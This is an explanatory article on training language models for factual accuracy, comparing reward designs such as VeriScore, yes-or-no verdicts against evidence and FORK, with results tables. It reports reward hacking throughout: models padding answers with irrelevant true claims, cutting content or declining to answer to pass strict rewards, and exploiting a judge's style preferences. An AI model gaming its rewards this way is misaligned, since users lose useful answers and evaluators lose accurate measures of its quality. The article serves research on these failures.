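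Rewarding precision and detail produced the answers with the highest precision, but they were also the least popular because the model padded them with true statements that had little to do with the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in an early experiment replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many facts about immigration law.

Under this formula, an answer with 15 supported claims out of 20 gets 15/21, or 0.71, for precision. Adding ten true but irrelevant claims raises this to 25/31, or 0.81. If the padding makes the answer lose the comparison, the answer loses the relevance bonus of 0.1, which is slightly more than it gained. Adding twenty irrelevant claims would raise precision to 0.85, a gain larger than the lost bonus, so the bonus discourages padding but doesn't rule it out.

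A model can also raise its precision by making fewer claims. Training the model to imitate the most precise of ten sample answers raised precision to 55.9% but reduced the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5.

VeriScore both supplied the reward and measured the results, though with different underlying models, and nobody checked the answers by hand. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the trained model learning to write claims that VeriScore tends to accept.

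### One verdict for the whole answer

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a binary reward. A language model compares the whole answer with passages from relevant web pages, without splitting the answer into claims. The reward is 1 if the model finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise, so adding true but unimportant statements can't make up for an error.

They trained Qwen3-8B on this verdict and on two alternatives. Quality here is the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares answers to general requests:

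| Reward | Wrong claims in long answers | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9% | 54.7% |
| Holistic quality rating from 0 to 10 | 65.4% | 55.0% |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.2% |
| Yes-or-no verdict against evidence | 37.5% | 53.9% |

Training on the holistic quality rating made the answers slightly less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the answer's rating by only 0.1. But the most successful reward was also a judgment of the whole answer, a yes-or-no verdict on accuracy alone from a judge that had evidence. Rating the answer as a whole therefore doesn't by itself explain why the quality rating failed.

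The form of the verdict mattered too. When the same judge used the same kind of evidence to rate accuracy from 0 to 10, the trained model exploited the judge's preference for certain styles. Turning VeriScore into a yes-or-no reward with a pass mark of 50% also lowered quality, but answers with many errors could still pass. The researchers didn't test a claim-by-claim reward that fails an answer for a single false claim, so it's unclear whether splitting answers into claims did any harm.

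The two accuracy rewards also treat missing evidence differently. If no retrieved page mentions an invented detail, VeriScore counts the detail as unsupported, but the yes-or-no verdict does not penalize it.

### How models game all-or-nothing verdicts

An all-or-nothing reward favors short answers, because every extra claim is another chance to fail. An answer with no claims always passes.

Chen, Asai and colleagues saw this happen in one test when they set β, the weight on staying close to the original model, to 0.001, and the model wrote very short, uninformative answers. Tripling β prevented this. In their main results, biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly everything the model dropped was wrong.

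Their reward also gives full marks for "I don't know". On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the trained model declined to answer 55% of the time. Wrong answers fell from 71% to 27% of the total, while correct ones fell only from about 20% to 18%.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, found a larger loss of useful content. Their strictest reward was 1 only if an answer had no unsupported or contradicted sentence. They compared it with rewards for covering a list of key points, which language models had written for each question. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

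| Reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Coverage of key points | Factual sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 |
| Support | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 |
| Key points | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 |
| Support, key points and relevance | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 |

The combined reward gives support a weight of 0.5, key points 0.4 and relevance 0.1. It improved both support and coverage, but produced less than half the gain in support that came from rewarding support alone. The trade-off was much smaller for a second model, based on DeepSeek-R1. Rewarding support alone cut that model's coverage from 36.4% to 16.3%, while weighting support and key points equally raised it to 45.7% with almost as many fully supported answers (49.9% compared with 51.2%).

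Wang and colleagues' reward penalizes unsupported claims as well as contradictions, which may be why it suppressed more content than Chen, Asai and colleagues' reward did. This explanation is uncertain because the studies also used different models and questions.

Another possible remedy is to treat "I don't know" separately from right and wrong answers. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes an earlier system, TruthRL, that did this and greatly reduced false answers.

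### Rewarding accuracy and coverage together

Rewarding coverage alone creates the opposite problem. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, trained a small model to cover key points in answers to medical questions. The answers became nearly four times as long, and a language model preferred them to the original model's answers only 3.1% of the time.

Their alternative reward, FORK, combines coverage with the share of sentences that are both correct and necessary. The sentences that address a key point split one unit of credit equally. If four sentences make the same point, each gets a quarter, so repetition adds no reward. F1 at K also combines precision and coverage, but it measures coverage against a number of claims instead of specific points.

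They also trained a model on holistic preferences from a language model that had instructions to consider coverage, necessity and correctness:

| Reward | Coverage | Correct and necessary sentences | Preferred to original model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – |
| Coverage only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% |
| Holistic preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% |
| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% |

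FORK did better on all three measures, although the second closely matches FORK's own reward. In the last column, FORK and holistic preference differ little. With another judging prompt, FORK won 84.8% of comparisons with the original model and holistic preference won 80.8%. On HealthBench, holistic preference was slightly ahead, at 89.4% to FORK's 88.6%. Clear instructions may therefore give a holistic judge much of the benefit of sentence-level scoring, at least when another language model judges the results.

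Combined scores can hide a drop in factual support. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) describes medical models trained only on whether they reached the right outcome. Their factual support score fell by 0.43 points, but the average of five quality scores rose from 3.42 to 3.65 because correctness, relevance and consistency improved. Adding a reward for faithfulness to the evidence raised factual support from 2.82 to 4.55 and barely changed correctness.

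### What OpenAI reports

One of OpenAI's aims in training GPT-5 was to reduce factual errors. The model's system card reports claim-level error rates as test results, but doesn't say whether OpenAI also used them as a reward. By contrast, it says that OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, and used the score in training.

OpenAI also compared its automated checker with people, and the two agreed on 75% of claims. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the checker tended to identify more real errors than people did. This fits the evidence that human raters miss many errors, but OpenAI was assessing its own checker.

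The results show little sign that GPT-5's reasoning version became more accurate mainly by saying less. On real ChatGPT requests, OpenAI counted 7.2 correct claims per answer for this version and 7.7 for o3. Together with the published error rates, these counts imply about 0.3 wrong claims per answer, compared with 1.1 for o3. The fast version had a larger drop in correct claims, from GPT-4o's 6.8 to 5.9.

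Declining to answer played a much larger part on short questions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two small reasoning models on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (small reasoning version) | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank o4-mini first, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong ones.
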